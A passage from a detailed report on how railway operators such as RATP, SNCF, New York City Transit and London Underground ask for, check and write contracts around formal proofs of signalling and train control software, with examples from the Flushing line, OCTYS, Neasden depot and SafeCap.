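SNCF's approach gives a buyer more control than RATP's checks on finished software. The buyer sets the rules, can change them, and can give them to a second supplier. The approach also avoids most of the legal difficulty that RATP had with naming the B method, because European law lets a buyer describe the function it needs. Some of that difficulty could return if only one or two firms had an interpreter for the buyer's notation.

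Formal notation does not guarantee that suppliers will understand the rules. Banci, working from SNCF's diagrams, called the rule for releasing points "not completely clear" and dropped several terms from other rules because they seemed poorly explained. The original rule for forming a route had a box for "other conditions, if any", which no machine can execute until somebody fills it in. A supplier would have to ask about each such gap or guess.

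The buyer therefore needs signalling engineers who can write formal models, maintain them for decades and answer questions about them. Antoni and Ammad wanted infrastructure engineers to master formal methods, and saw this as a way to show that more safety need not cost more. This is plausible for a national network, which can spread the cost of writing one set of rules over hundreds of stations. A city with two metro lines would spend nearly as much to write rules for only those lines. It would probably do better to adopt a specification that a larger railway has already proved, if that railway would share it and the operating rules were similar enough.

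Liability is harder to assess. Suppose that SNCF's list for route 36–4 omits signal 11, a supplier's equipment executes the list exactly, and two trains receive conflicting routes. If the supplier had written the rules, SNCF could argue that the product was defective, but here the supplier can answer that its equipment did what the contract required. A buyer could reduce its exposure by obliging suppliers to report any error they notice, though proving that a supplier had noticed one would be difficult. The change may be smaller than it looks for SNCF, which was already responsible for putting every interlocking into service, but an operator that has always bought complete systems would take on a new risk.

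An error in a shared specification also spreads further than an error in one supplier's program. If three supplier groups all execute the buyer's rules, a mistake in those rules appears in every station with a similar layout, rather than only in one group's stations, and comparing the three products will not reveal it because all three contain it. The buyer can correct the mistake once for the whole network, but someone has to find it first. The engineers who wrote the rules are poorly placed to do that, so a buyer that owns its specification especially needs people outside the team to examine the properties and the list of feared events.

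## Deciding whether to accept a proof

New York City Transit and RATP have each had an outside firm, ClearSy of France, examine the design of a whole train control system. Most of the proofs described so far cover only one program or one interlocking. ClearSy worked on the Flushing line in New York and on OCTYS in Paris, and set out to prove that trains could not collide, derail on unlocked points or go too fast.

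It makes sense for the buyer to check first which properties were proved, because if those are the wrong properties, the other checks don't matter. The next things to check are the assumptions, the match between the model and the running system, the proof tool, and anything left unproved. The buyer has to repeat some of these checks after the system changes.

### Two proofs of whole systems

Thales supplied the CBTC for the Flushing line, line 7 of the New York subway. The trains still have drivers, and trains that CBTC does not control can also use the line. ClearSy modelled the system in Event-B, a version of the B method that describes whole systems and does not generate code. *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013) describes each part of the system, such as a relay, an on-board computer or a braking train, only by the properties it should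 have, and derives the absence of accidents from those properties.

About half of the effort went into working out the argument in ordinary language. ClearSy's engineers did this with Thales and New York City Transit, in teleconferences that averaged about four hours every two weeks. Modelling and proof in Event-B took a third, and proofreading and documentation took a sixth. Besides the models and proof files, ClearSy delivered a "book of assumptions" in plain English, which Sabatier and Burdy call the main output.

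RATP had a particular reason to want such a proof, because the parts of OCTYS can come from different suppliers. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier, 2017) points out that every part could meet its own requirements while the whole was still unsafe. The responsibility would then probably fall on RATP, which puts the parts together. ClearSy started with about a dozen specification documents and three analysts, later increased to five. Siemens was the expert on the design, and the three companies met every month. Bonvoisin expected the project to run from April 2016 to the end of 2017, and it was still unfinished when the paper appeared in October 2017.

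Both accounts come from people who did the work. Five of the OCTYS paper's six authors were from ClearSy and the other was from RATP.

### The properties

The main property on the Flushing line is that each train always has a protection zone, a stretch of track that overlaps no other train's zone, contains no obstacle and has only locked points. The train must also be able to stop inside this zone with its own brakes. Without the words "its own brakes", a train that stopped only because it had hit the one in front could satisfy the property. A second property rules out excessive speed.

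A buyer should compare the proved properties with its own list of hazards, because familiar words can have narrow meanings. In the Flushing proof, "no derailment" covers wrongly set or unlocked points and excessive speed, but not worn wheels. Even a perfect signalling proof would not prevent a derailment caused by worn wheels. After an RER B train derailed near Denfert-Rochereau in June 2020, the French accident investigation bureau recommended that maintenance staff monitor ridges forming on the wheels (BEA-TT, 2026).

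A property that is too weak is hard to notice because the proof succeeds. An engineer can expose it by putting a known fault into the design and running the proof again. Suppose the property is "points never move while a train stands on them". If the engineer removes the rule that locks points in front of an approaching train and the proof still succeeds, the property does not cover points that move just before the train arrives.

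Unused requirements can be another sign. On OCTYS, ClearSy recorded which of the specification's requirements its proofs relied on. If no proof used a requirement marked as safety-critical, either the requirement was unnecessary or the analysts had missed a danger. It could be hard to tell which, because OCTYS was based on older systems that engineers had developed over many years.

### The assumptions

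ClearSy treats everything the proof takes for granted as an assumption, including the laws of physics and the behaviour of drivers. For each one, the Flushing book gives a precise definition, the kind of expert who can validate it, and ways to test it on the finished equipment.

Sabatier and Burdy use a simplified teaching example to show how a reasonable assumption can be slightly wrong. When a signaller cancels a route, its signal turns red. If a train is near, the interlocking waits before it unlocks the points, so that the driver has time to stop. If the train has already passed the signal, a track sensor detects it and the points stay locked. The argument assumes that the driver can see the signal until the sensor detects the train. But the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before reaching it, and the sensor begins slightly beyond it. If a train stops in this gap, its driver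 cannot see the signal and the sensor does not detect the train. If the signaller then cancels the route, the points unlock, and the driver may move on over them. ClearSy does not report this fault from line 7.

An assumption can also contain a wrong number. Suppose a proof assumes that the system detects a train within 1 second. Trains run at 20 metres per second, and the design allows for 50 metres of undetected movement. A train covers only 20 metres in 1 second, so the tool proves that the margin is large enough. But measurements on the finished line show a delay of 3 seconds, in which a train covers 60 metres, 10 more than the margin. Every proof obligation is still proved, and running the proof again would not reveal the problem, because the tool would still use the 1-second figure.

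The proof would be more useful if it treated the delay as a variable and derived the longest safe value, which is 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5 seconds. The buyer could then test the system against that limit. The tests would need to include the slowest cases, since delays that average 1 second can occasionally reach 3.

ClearSy derived a limit of this kind for OCTYS. RATP's interlockings locate trains with track circuits, electrical sensors that each report whether a train is on one section of track. A broken track circuit reports its section as occupied, which is safe but holds up traffic. The OCTYS zone controller therefore also works out where trains are, as a backup. The interlocking treats a section as free if either the track circuit or the zone controller reports it free.

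The backup slows detection. With a track circuit alone, the interlocking registers a train after about 200 milliseconds, but the backup adds time for communication and calculation. If the interlocking registers the section behind the train as free before it registers the next one as occupied, it briefly detects no train in either section and may unlock points that the train has not yet crossed.

To find the limit, start the clock when the front of the train enters the new section. The interlocking sees that section occupied after the longest detection delay at the latest. The rear leaves the old section once the train has travelled its own length, and the interlocking sees that section free after the shortest release delay at the earliest. The new section must appear occupied before the old one appears free, which gives this condition:

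longest detection delay − shortest release delay ≤ shortest train length ÷ highest speed

For a 75-metre train at 20 metres per second, the delays may differ by at most 3.75 seconds. The full proof also allows for gaps between track circuits and for train ends that the circuits cannot detect.

ClearSy confirmed that the real OCTYS values satisfied the condition. But the documents it had received contained neither the condition nor the argument for it. The system was safe in this respect, though a future supplier or maintenance engineer could have changed a delay without knowing there was a limit.

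Some assumptions can only be probable. Sabatier and Burdy give the target for head-on collisions as less than one in 10⁹ hours, or one in about 114,000 years. They conclude that no single assumption can fail more often than that. Each assumption may need an even stricter target. If a proof rests on a hundred assumptions that can each fail once in 10⁹ hours, at least one of them could fail as often as once in 10⁷ hours, or about every 1,140 years.

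Assumptions can also contradict each other. Suppose the assumption in one file is that the zone controller receives a report of every train within 1 second, and the assumption in another is that the radio message carrying the report takes at least 2 seconds. No railway can satisfy both. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a tool could prove that trains never collide even if the design allows collisions.

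A buyer can check for contradictory assumptions by having the tool try to prove something absurd, such as 1 = 2, or find one ordinary journey that satisfies every assumption. As another test, Déharbe and colleagues removed assumptions that their written argument needed and confirmed that the proof then failed. If a proof still succeeds without an assumption it should need, the remaining assumptions may contradict each other, or the model may not represent the written argument.

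### The running code and data

A system-level proof usually doesn't show that the software follows the design. ClearSy modelled the Flushing algorithms in detail, including how the on-board computer counts pulses from the wheel sensors, but it did not review the code. Its proof therefore assumes that the computers follow the algorithms. Comparing the proof with the code takes work because they may represent the same thing differently. For example, the proof may treat a train's position as a single distance along the line, while the program stores a track segment and a distance within it.

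Sabatier and Burdy want the customer to help choose the level of detail. A proof done without the relay diagrams has to assume that the interlocking delays unlocking if a signaller cancels a route while a train is in the approach zone, and someone must then establish that it does. A proof that uses the diagrams instead assumes that the circuits match them, which an engineer can check by inspection. The second proof costs more, but it could reveal a relay fault that bypasses the delay.

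RATP planned to close the gap by turning ClearSy's assumptions about each part into properties that its own laboratory would prove from the supplier's code. Blanc and Ordioni took three properties of the zone controller from the OCTYS study. The controller must have a record of every train in its area. It must record each train no further forward than its real position, with an allowance for rolling back. The recorded order of the trains must also match their real order. In June 2019, RATP was still investigating these and other properties, and the system-level argument did not yet rest on proved software.

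The model can also leave out something that matters. Déharbe and colleagues worried that a remote part of a document might describe a function that would bypass the mechanisms they had proved. They saw no alternative to reading every section of the source documents and checking that it did not contradict the model. This reading is slow, but a buyer should ask for the record of it, because the proof tool cannot detect a function missing from the model.

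Stale data are easier to detect. Suppose the supplier proves version 12 of the configuration data, and a contractor then moves a signal and installs version 13. The certificate is genuine, but it applies to the layout before the contractor moved the signal. The buyer can detect the mismatch by comparing the checksums (short numbers computed from a file's contents) of the proved and installed files.

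### The tool

The European standards sort software tools by the harm an error in them could do. A class T2 tool supports testing or verification. An error in it can leave a fault undetected but cannot put one into the running software. The 2024 version of Atelier B was due for certification in this class, but CLEARSY noted that the certificate would not cover code generation. A faulty code generator can introduce errors, so a buyer of software generated with Atelier B needs separate evidence for that step. This does not matter for the Flushing and OCTYS models, because they produce no code.

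Some data-checking tools have a second, independent tool that repeats their checks. Ter Beek and colleagues also describe a simple test that a buyer could copy. Siemens ran its new data checker on data containing deliberate errors. Siemens expected three errors, but the checker found four, and the fourth was a real defect that manual review had missed. If a checker finds fewer errors than the buyer planted, the buyer should not accept its results on the real data.

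ClearSy tried to write its proofs so that engineers who do not know Event-B could follow the argument. The OCTYS paper shows why both the formal version and the prose version need checking. Its formula for the detection delays is correct, but a sentence below it reverses the condition, requiring the time a train takes to cover its own length to be no greater than the difference between the delays. If a mistake like this appeared in a book of assumptions, a supplier could follow the text and build something unsafe, even though the tool had proved the formula.

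### Unproved and failed items

The supplier should account for every proof obligation that the tool did not prove automatically. If an engineer added a rule to help the prover, someone else must check that the rule is true, since a false rule can be as harmful as a contradiction. If the supplier replaced a missing proof with an argument or a test, the buyer should judge that evidence separately and not count the obligation as proved.

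A failed item does not always mean rejection. In the example with a 3-second delay, the buyer could demand faster detection or a longer margin. It could also limit trains to 16 metres per second, since 16 × 3 = 48 metres, which is within the margin. The line could then open, but trains would run slower than the buyer had paid for. The speed limit would also become a new assumption, which the on-board computer or the driver would have to enforce.

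On OCTYS, the items that needed action were mostly gaps in the documents. Depending on the gap, ClearSy could ask RATP to reword a requirement, submit an unwritten assumption to a specialist for approval, or prove a new property itself. ClearSy also worked out limits for suppliers to use. For example, when a signal turns red, the zone controller may not know whether a train has just passed it or a signaller has cancelled the route. Immediate braking would stop trains needlessly, but if the controller waits too long, a train can run onto unlocked points. ClearSy calculated the last safe moment to brake, so all suppliers have the same limit and can choose how to meet it.

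Not every finding led to a correction. Déharbe and colleagues admit that a finding has an effect only if the design experts have time to examine it and find it convincing. ClearSy arrived after the OCTYS design was finished, so any change affected documents that several suppliers were already using. On the Flushing line, it could make recommendations to Thales and New York City Transit while they were still working on the system. Neither account lists a design fault that the customer forced a supplier to correct, or a contract that changed as a result. The OCTYS paper shows that the analysts found missing conditions in the specification, but not that finding them prevented an accident.

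### After a change

Changes outside the software can also be a reason to repeat a proof, and they are easier to overlook than changes to the software itself. In the OCTYS example, a 75-metre train at 20 metres per second allowed a difference of 3.75 seconds between the delays. If the operator raises the speed to 25 metres per second, the limit falls to 3 seconds. If it buys 45-metre trains and keeps the old speed, the limit falls to 2.25 seconds. Either change would make a system with a difference of 3.5 seconds unsafe, even with the same software.

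A book of assumptions lets an engineer look up which assumptions a change affects. New trains, for instance, affect the minimum train length and the braking force, but not the map of the track circuits. The models can also be useful beyond one line. Ter Beek and colleagues report that ClearSy reused large parts of the Flushing models in a second New York project, even though the interlocking was different, and that this considerably reduced the work.

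### Looking for a failure on a proved line

French and British investigators have described several failures that a proof of the software alone would not have prevented. In December 2019, a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes crossed points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 but the on-board display showed 170. According to Ter Beek and colleagues' summary of BEA-TT's *Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse* (2021), the cause was an error in the configuration data that verification had missed. The body that had assessed the system responded by calling for formal proof tools, so it seems unlikely that anyone had used them properly on these data.

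Data can also go missing while trains are running. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes a morning in October 2017 when a Welsh line's signalling system was not sending temporary speed limits to trains. One train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h instead of 30. A proof that the on-board computer enforces every limit it receives would still have been valid, but it would not have covered limits that the train never received.

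Two automatic metro trains collided at Bagatelle station in Toulouse in June 2013. The keywords of BEA-TT's *Rapport d'enquête technique sur le tamponnement de deux rames du métro automatique* (2016) include adhesion, tyres and the running surface, but not software. Adhesion determines how quickly a train can stop, so a braking proof has to assume a minimum value for it.

None of these cases is known to involve formally proved software, and none of the sources discussed here reports an accident caused by a fault in such software. That is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Even a hundred railway lines running for 25 years would provide only 2,500 years of experience, while the target is one head-on collision in 114,000 years. Failed projects may also go unreported. Ter Beek and colleagues found no literature on railway projects in which formal methods had substantially failed, but they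 suspect such failures have happened, since companies have dropped pilot projects without explaining why.

### What lets a buyer refuse

Refusal is hardest when the opening date is fixed. According to RATP's *Un acteur industriel au service du bien commun*, the company opened three extended lines between April and June 2024, in time for the Paris Olympics. One of them, line 14, also had a new automatic control system. Nothing suggests that RATP accepted a doubtful proof to meet the date. But a buyer that found a serious fault a month before such an opening would have to choose between publicly missing the date and opening with a risk that passengers cannot see. Sabatier and Burdy therefore advise that the proof team start before the design is finished.

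Equipment can enter service while a proof for equipment of the same type is still under way. Ter Beek and colleagues report that safety verification of SNCF's ARGOS interlockings began in 2023 and was continuing in 2026, using the signalling workshop described in the previous section. The first ARGOS line opened in November 2025. The verification they describe covers interlockings from Hitachi and Thales, but the equipment on that line may have come from another supplier.

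The buyer also needs a contractual right to delay service. If the contract requires only compliance with the standard, a supplier whose independent assessor is satisfied can argue that it has done its job, whatever the buyer's proof shows. The contract must therefore make acceptance of the system conditional on a proof that the buyer has accepted. Even then, the buyer may have no claim if every part meets its requirements and the danger arises from how the parts interact. RATP wrote the basic OCTYS specification with its suppliers, so a supplier could reasonably ask to be paid for a change that the specification had not required.

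Payment milestones give the supplier a reason to finish the proof, provided the sum is large enough. Suppose a buyer holds back €5 million of a €100 million contract until it accepts the proof. If fixing a fault would cost the supplier €8 million, it would lose less by giving up the €5 million. The buyer would have to hold back more, or keep the right to reject the whole system. Neither of ClearSy's accounts mentions a payment or an opening date that depended on the proof.

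A buyer can wait for a proof if it has a fallback, such as conventional evidence. RATP planned to put its first PHPI interlocking into service in 2016 after ordinary validation and to use formal proof on later ones, so an unfinished proof would not have delayed the opening.

An older signalling system is a stronger fallback. OCTYS leaves the points under the control of the existing interlocking, which already protects trains without CBTC. If RATP refused a new zone controller, it could presumably keep running trains under the old signals, but less often. The Flushing line also has signals for trains that CBTC does not control, and trackside devices that stop any train that passes a red signal. But CBTC saves money partly by letting a railway remove much of this older equipment, and a buyer that removes it before accepting the proof loses its best alternative to the new system.

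## Buying through contractors: London Underground and British signalling

No clause has been found in which London Underground required formal proof, though it is often named alongside RATP as an operator that did. The support agreement for one of its depots protects it well against a supplier that fails or withdraws support, but gives it little power to check safety software itself. On Britain's main lines, universities and suppliers did most of the early work on formal proof, and the industry itself asked for "automated verification", a looser requirement.

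An article by a supplier also counts against the claim about London. In Rail Engineer in 2017, Pete Duggan, chief engineer at Siemens Rail Automation, gave four examples of buyers whose contracts required formal proof before signalling entered service: RATP, New York City Transit, the Stockholm metro and Trafikverket, the Swedish infrastructure manager. London Underground was not among them, although Siemens had long supplied it and Duggan would probably have known of a similar requirement there. He may have been wrong to include RATP, since Dmitrieva had said three years earlier that it was only allowed to encourage proof.

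### Neasden depot as a test site

London Underground also had doubts about safety software in the 1980s. According to Connor's *London Underground Signalling*, the operator tried its first computer-based interlocking at Neasden, a large depot in north-west London, because there were no passengers there. Westinghouse supplied the system, which began work in 1988, a year before SACEM entered service in Paris.

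The depot was a demanding test, with 110 point machines, 167 signals and 388 routes. Three processors ran in parallel, and the system issued a command only if at least two agreed. This protects against a failing processor, but not against a mistake in a program that all three share. If all three had run the faulty interlocking from the first section, they would have agreed to move the points under a locked route.

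Another supplier tested an interlocking at Northolt by running it in "shadow mode" alongside the existing one. Such a trial can expose errors only in situations that arise while it runs. Connor mentions formal methods only in a footnote, but he was writing a general history, so this is only weak evidence that nobody in London used them.

### Metronet buys an interlocking from Thales

From 2003 to 2010, under a public-private partnership, London Underground ran the trains while private contractors, Metronet and Tube Lines, maintained and renewed the track and signalling. The contractors therefore bought the signalling. If London Underground had wanted formal proof, it would have had to impose the requirement on a contractor, which would have had to pass it on to the supplier.

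Metronet bought a new interlocking for Neasden depot in 2008. The Engineer's *Thales supplies new signalling system* reports a £10 million contract for Thales's LockTrac 6172 PMI, which RATP already used. Thales was to install it over the depot's existing equipment by late 2009. The purchase contract dates from 17 March 2008, according to LUL Nominee SSL's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2018), under which Thales supports the system. LUL Nominee SSL is a Transport for London company that took over Metronet's role on these lines after Metronet collapsed.

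The product probably did not come with a formal proof. Work on the tools for proving Thales's interlockings in Paris had begun only in November 2007, four months before the Neasden contract. Behnia and colleagues published their proof of the line 3bis interlocking in 2008, when that interlocking was already in service. RATP's use of the product therefore did not mean that Metronet was buying a proved one.

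Even a finished proof from Paris would have covered only the sites it was made for. Neasden would have needed a new proof, run on its own configuration data. In 1988 it had more routes than the six partly proved Paris interlockings combined. There is no sign that Metronet ordered a proof for Neasden. If it did, the requirement would be in the 2008 purchase contract.

### What the support agreement lets the buyer see

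LUL Nominee SSL may use the Neasden software only as object code, the form that the computer runs. The company may not decompile the software or take it apart unless the law allows this or it must do so to connect the software to other systems. RATP's laboratory needs source code or design models for its proofs, so it could not have used its method under these terms.

The source code goes into escrow, where a third party keeps a copy and releases it only in events listed in a separate escrow contract. If Thales becomes insolvent, stops trading or fails to support the software, it must also try to transfer its rights in the software to the buyer. These terms are meant to keep the depot running without Thales, and do not help a buyer who doubts the software while Thales is still in business. A buyer who wanted to run its own proofs could make verification a release event, or ask for the code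 from the start.

The deposit also covers only software for items that were not in Thales's first catalogue of spares, so whether the original interlocking program is covered may depend on the 2008 contract. If Thales fails to set up the deposit or lets it lapse, the buyer may withhold a quarter of the support fees until Thales fixes this. Those fees are at most about £159,000 a year, excluding spares and repairs, so the buyer could withhold at most about £40,000 a year. A buyer could tie payment to a proof in the same way, but it would need to withhold much more to influence a major supplier.

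The terms on safety evidence are general. Thales must submit quality plans for approval and supply the documents the buyer needs to comply with health and safety law. It must also have a process for telling the buyer about technical changes that affect the version of any component. The clauses on quality, defects and variations do not mention formal proof. The audit clause gives access to software Thales uses in carrying out the agreement, but this access is for checking records and claims, so the clause would be a weak basis for demanding an interlocking's source code.

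Under the agreement, the buyer has 14 days after delivery to reject a faulty item, including software. It can also demand a correction during the warranty period, normally 12 months. Two weeks is enough to run an existing proof on a new version, but not to build a first one.

The buyer could have asked for more after signing the contract. The contract lets it order changes to the type, standard or quality of the services, and Thales may refuse only if a change would be illegal or technically impossible. In principle, these changes could include a proof of the next software version. But the buyer would have had to negotiate the price with Thales alone, without access to the source code that another firm would need to do the work.

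### Where the expertise was

When the buyer's maintenance staff cannot explain a failure at Neasden, they can ask Thales to analyse the interlocking's logs. A Thales engineer sends a first response within 24 working hours and a fuller one within 72. Every quarter, Thales reports on the logs it has examined and identifies any systematic faults. If an interlocking specialist has to visit the depot, the buyer pays for the specialist's return flights from Portugal.

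RATP went in the opposite direction with Thales's interlockings and had its own staff learn to adapt and validate them.

The support agreement does not show whether the partnership caused this difference by moving signalling purchases out of London Underground. It dates from 2014, after the partnership had ended, and does not show how many software specialists London Underground employed before 2003 or lost afterwards. A simpler explanation is that the agreement covers only one depot, whereas RATP had many computer-based interlockings to maintain. The annual fee might have paid for two or three engineers, who would have had little to do between faults. Even an operator that had always bought its own signalling might therefore have chosen to rely on Thales here.

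The contractors' signalling contracts passed back to London Underground only gradually. Its *Framework Agreement for Supply of Signalling Equipment, Services and Software Support* (2020), a contract with Siemens, records that the two companies holding Metronet's former responsibilities transferred their rights under earlier Siemens agreements to London Underground in April 2019, nine years after the partnership ended. During those years, the operator's own group was in charge again, but its signalling contracts were still spread over several companies.

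### The Siemens framework and the sub-surface lines

The Siemens framework covers equipment and support for several systems, including the Victoria line's automatic control equipment and the control centres of the Victoria and Central lines. It has clauses on audit, intellectual property and escrow, with two escrow agreements attached. None of its headings refers to formal proof, although such a requirement would more naturally belong in one of its technical specifications.

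The framework also lets Siemens decline an order if it no longer has people with the necessary skills and is unwilling to find them. It must then explain its reasons within 21 days and offer ways to limit the damage, such as the names of other suppliers, drawings, test equipment, or a free licence for London Underground to have the equipment made elsewhere. These measures are useful for replacing a relay or a circuit board, but a new supplier of safety software would also need to know why the program is safe, which drawings do not show. A proof, with its properties and assumptions, would preserve some of that knowledge.

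The partnership was over by the time London Underground bought new signalling for its sub-surface lines. Contracts Finder (2016), the British government's site for public contracts, lists a £759,749,500 contract awarded to Thales in July 2015 to design, supply, test and commission a CBTC system. The contract was worth about 76 times the price of the Neasden interlocking, so London Underground had far more reason to pay for a proof and more leverage to obtain one. It also used a negotiated procedure, so it could discuss a requirement for proof with the supplier before signing.

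Thales had already worked with a customer's proof team on New York's Flushing line, so a similar study in London would have been feasible. The notice does not mention one, but it leaves the technical requirements to a separate document, the Works Information. A requirement for proof could be there or in London Underground's engineering standards. The best place to start looking would be the redacted contract, which is attached to the notice in five parts.

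### SafeCap and the main lines

The main British example of formal proof in regular use is on Network Rail's national network. Most of its computer-based interlockings use Solid State Interlocking (SSI), a design from the 1980s. Each site's configuration data contain so many rules that they resemble a program.

SafeCap, a tool that checks these data, began in public research projects led by Newcastle University. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. An engineer first models the site's track plan, often working from a PDF image. SafeCap then translates the configuration data into a list of all the ways the interlocking can change its state, and checks each change against 55 signalling principles. One principle is that the interlocking may command points to move only if every track section over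 them is clear.

The proof is by induction, as in the first section, and SafeCap proves each principle separately for each possible change. One interlocking with 140 routes had 11,078 possible changes, so checking 55 principles took 55 × 11,078 = 609,290 small proofs. SafeCap finished them in 37 seconds. The largest of the three examples needed about 6.2 million proofs and took less than five minutes. Searching every combination of values for the data's variables would be impossible, since there can be around 2^2,000 combinations.

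The tool sometimes fails to prove a true statement. Iliasov and colleagues put the rate at less than one in 10,000 in recent work. At that rate, the interlocking with 609,290 proofs could still produce up to about 60 false alarms. A signalling engineer has to review each reported violation, and some real violations are intentional. For example, an operator may want two trains to be able to couple, which breaks the usual rule that keeps trains apart.

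SafeCap had checked 26 interlockings in two years. Six were trials, in which it consistently found known errors, including some that people had planted in the data. The other 20 were live commercial projects. Iliasov and colleagues report genuine errors among the violations SafeCap found but do not count them, so it is unclear how many faults ordinary checking would have missed. Two of the four authors are affiliated with The Formal Route, a company with an interest in the tool's success.

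SafeCap also reports what its developers call vulnerabilities, meaning code that is safe today but could become dangerous after a change elsewhere. Suppose a route has three parts, and the interlocking always releases them in the order 1, 2, 3. The programmer saves computing time by having the interlocking check only that part 3 is free before it moves the points, because parts 1 and 2 must then be free too. If an engineer later changes the order of release, the unchanged rule for the points no longer protects the train, and the engineer might not think to check that rule.

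Iliasov and colleagues consider it "almost hopeless" to prove the absence of collisions in the strictest sense, because drivers misjudge braking and some movements depend on people following procedures. They therefore take the properties they prove from the railway's signalling standards. Behnia and colleagues started from collision and derailment instead. Both teams end up proving rules about signals, points and tracks, so their approaches differ less in practice than they seem to. But if a standard omits a danger, SafeCap won't detect it either. Its developers rely on the long experience behind the standards to make this unlikely.

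### A requirement that does not name formal proof

SafeCap's first commercial users had to meet a new industry requirement for automated verification of SSI data. A cross-industry group led by Network Rail had approved the tool for British projects. The requirement is the closest British parallel to RATP's early demand that suppliers use B, but it leaves suppliers much more freedom.

Rail Engineer cites a Network Rail standard that, before the requirement, had already proposed automation, which could make up for a shortage of skilled staff, but practical tools had often been hard to find. RATP faced a similar problem with B and paid for a tool. In Britain, public research projects supported the early development of SafeCap, and the firms running the signalling projects presumably paid for the commercial checks.

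Newcastle University's *The SafeCap approach to automated verification* (2019) divides automated verification into automated test scripts, which are easy to introduce but limited, and formal verification, which is comprehensive. If the industry's requirement uses the term the same way, a supplier could meet it with a program that runs a few thousand tests. The requirement's wording avoids the legal difficulties RATP had with B, but a buyer who wants every case checked needs to ask for that explicitly.

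### Siemens tries proof for itself

Siemens's predecessor, Invensys Rail, began its own trials in 2001, long before this requirement. It worked with the National Physical Laboratory, which distributed Prover Technology's tools in Britain. Duggan writes in Rail Engineer that the attempt failed commercially, partly because requirements that had seemed clear were imprecise. Experienced signalling engineers kept much of the detail in their heads.

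A later version of the company's Westrace interlocking could hold ten times as much configuration data, which left more room for errors. Siemens returned to Prover Technology and tried its tools on data for the line from Shrewsbury to Crewe, a Network Rail project. Once engineers had set up the rules, the tools generated the interlocking's data, tested them and checked their safety in under 40 minutes. This was a prototype and did not replace the project's normal checks. John McDermid of the University of York, who assessed the process independently, approved of Siemens's strategy but warned that formal methods are "not a panacea".

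The third trial was for an overseas metro. Siemens tested the first three versions of the data conventionally and the fourth with Prover's tools alone. Duggan reports that Siemens could check later changes the same way. He does not name the metro or say whether it had asked for proof.

Siemens also worked with Swansea University from 2007 to 2022. *Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs*, by James, Moller and Roggenbach, describes a tool for checking interlocking programs written in Ladder Logic, a graphical language based on relay circuits. Each line, or rung, computes one yes-or-no value. The first version handled two small programs of about 300 rungs and around five safety principles. It saved time by leaving out rungs that could not affect the property being checked, which reduced one program from 331 rungs to an average of 60.

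The later version covers about 350 principles. Siemens has used it on about ten interlockings with up to 12,000 rungs, taking about two hours for each. It found mistakes that Siemens considers impossible to detect by testing. But for 35–40% of the 350 or so properties, the tool could find neither a proof nor a counterexample. James and colleagues report that in a student project, a newer algorithm decided all of these unresolved properties in less than a second each. Siemens's tool did not yet include that algorithm.

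People on the two Siemens projects seem to have viewed faults that last a single program cycle differently. Duggan considers it an advantage of proof that it can reveal a safety requirement failing for one cycle, which tests rarely catch. The Swansea team found that some outputs changed for one cycle and then changed back, too quickly to visibly affect the railway. Signalling engineers were not very concerned, so the team added an option to ignore such changes. James and colleagues advise using it only after studying the original counterexample. A buyer who is told that the proof found no faults should therefore ask whether the supplier had switched this option on.

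The tool was designed to read programs for Westrace, which Connor says London Underground also uses, so London Underground could have been a natural customer for the work. James and colleagues do not name the railways whose interlockings they checked or mention a customer who asked for proof. They describe the project as technology transfer from the university to Siemens, and had not yet made a formal business case for using the tool in everyday work.

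### Who writes the rules, and who accepts the proof

Each of these projects had to turn signalling rules into formal properties. The SafeCap team wrote 55, Siemens and Swansea wrote about 350, and for the Prover work Siemens collected requirements from Network Rail's modular signalling handbook and many other standards. These counts can't be compared directly because the teams worked on different products and may have divided the rules differently. A buyer who received proofs from all three would have to compare three definitions of a safe interlocking. SNCF tried to avoid this by writing the formal specification itself. In Britain, suppliers and researchers did much of that work, so they learned in detail where the rules were vague or contradictory.

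British buyers could also encourage proof without requiring it. Suppliers save little money by providing a proof if they still have to do all the usual tests, so they would have a commercial reason to provide one if Network Rail or London Underground agreed to accept a sound proof instead of certain tests. In 2022 SafeCap was still advisory, and its developers were preparing a safety case so that suppliers could use it in place of some manual checks. The Swansea team likewise hoped that rail authorities would one day accept its proofs as evidence for certification.

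## When vendors, regulators or defence ministries lead instead

In Britain, suppliers and researchers did much of the work on proof without a railway contract requiring it. Proofs were also produced for other products without a customer like RATP. Siemens says it kept using the B method for metros worldwide because proof lowered its costs. A Canadian regulator obtained a proof by withholding a nuclear station's licence. The British and American defence ministries wrote formal methods into their standards for suppliers, but neither requirement lasted in its original form.

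| Product | Who asked for proof | Who paid | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alstom's and Siemens's metro systems | Mostly the suppliers themselves | The suppliers, across many sales | The suppliers' safety staff, then each line's assessor |
| Shutdown software at Darlington, Canada | The nuclear regulator | The electricity company | The regulator, with a hired adviser |
| Airliner software | Nobody, but a developer may offer it | The developer | The aviation authority |
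| British defence equipment | The Ministry of Defence | The contractor, and probably the ministry through the price | The contractor, through a safety case and reviews |
| US computers for classified data | The Defense Department | The computer maker | A government evaluation centre |

### Suppliers that kept proof for their own reasons

Siemens acquired the B method along with Matra, the supplier that RATP had required to use it on Météor. *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Essamé and Dollé, 2006) reports that Siemens went on to use B for all the safety-critical software in its train control systems, and that it believed B lowered total development costs. But if Siemens had written all such software in B since Météor, it had no recent conventional project of its own against which to compare those costs.

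The Canarsie line in New York was an early sale abroad. METRO Magazine's *New York Awards Communications-Based Train Control Contract* (1999) reports that a consortium led by Siemens and Matra won the $135 million contract with a system that built on Météor's technology. The line has 24 stations and runs day and night, and trains without CBTC equipment shared the track with equipped trains. The figures in *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Dollé, 2007), the slides for the earlier paper, add up to about 273,000 lines of B, compared with 115,000 for Météor. The number of proof obligations roughly tripled, from 27,800 to 82,500. To keep the work manageable, Siemens used a tool that automated part of the refinement with about 500 rewriting rules. The slides define an "expert" in B as someone with one year's experience, so a firm that uses the method on every project can apparently train its own specialists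 fairly quickly.

It is unclear whether New York City Transit's Canarsie contract required formal proof. Pete Duggan of Siemens later named the agency among the buyers whose contracts did, but he did not say which contracts. If Canarsie was one of them, the agency was asking for something its supplier already did.

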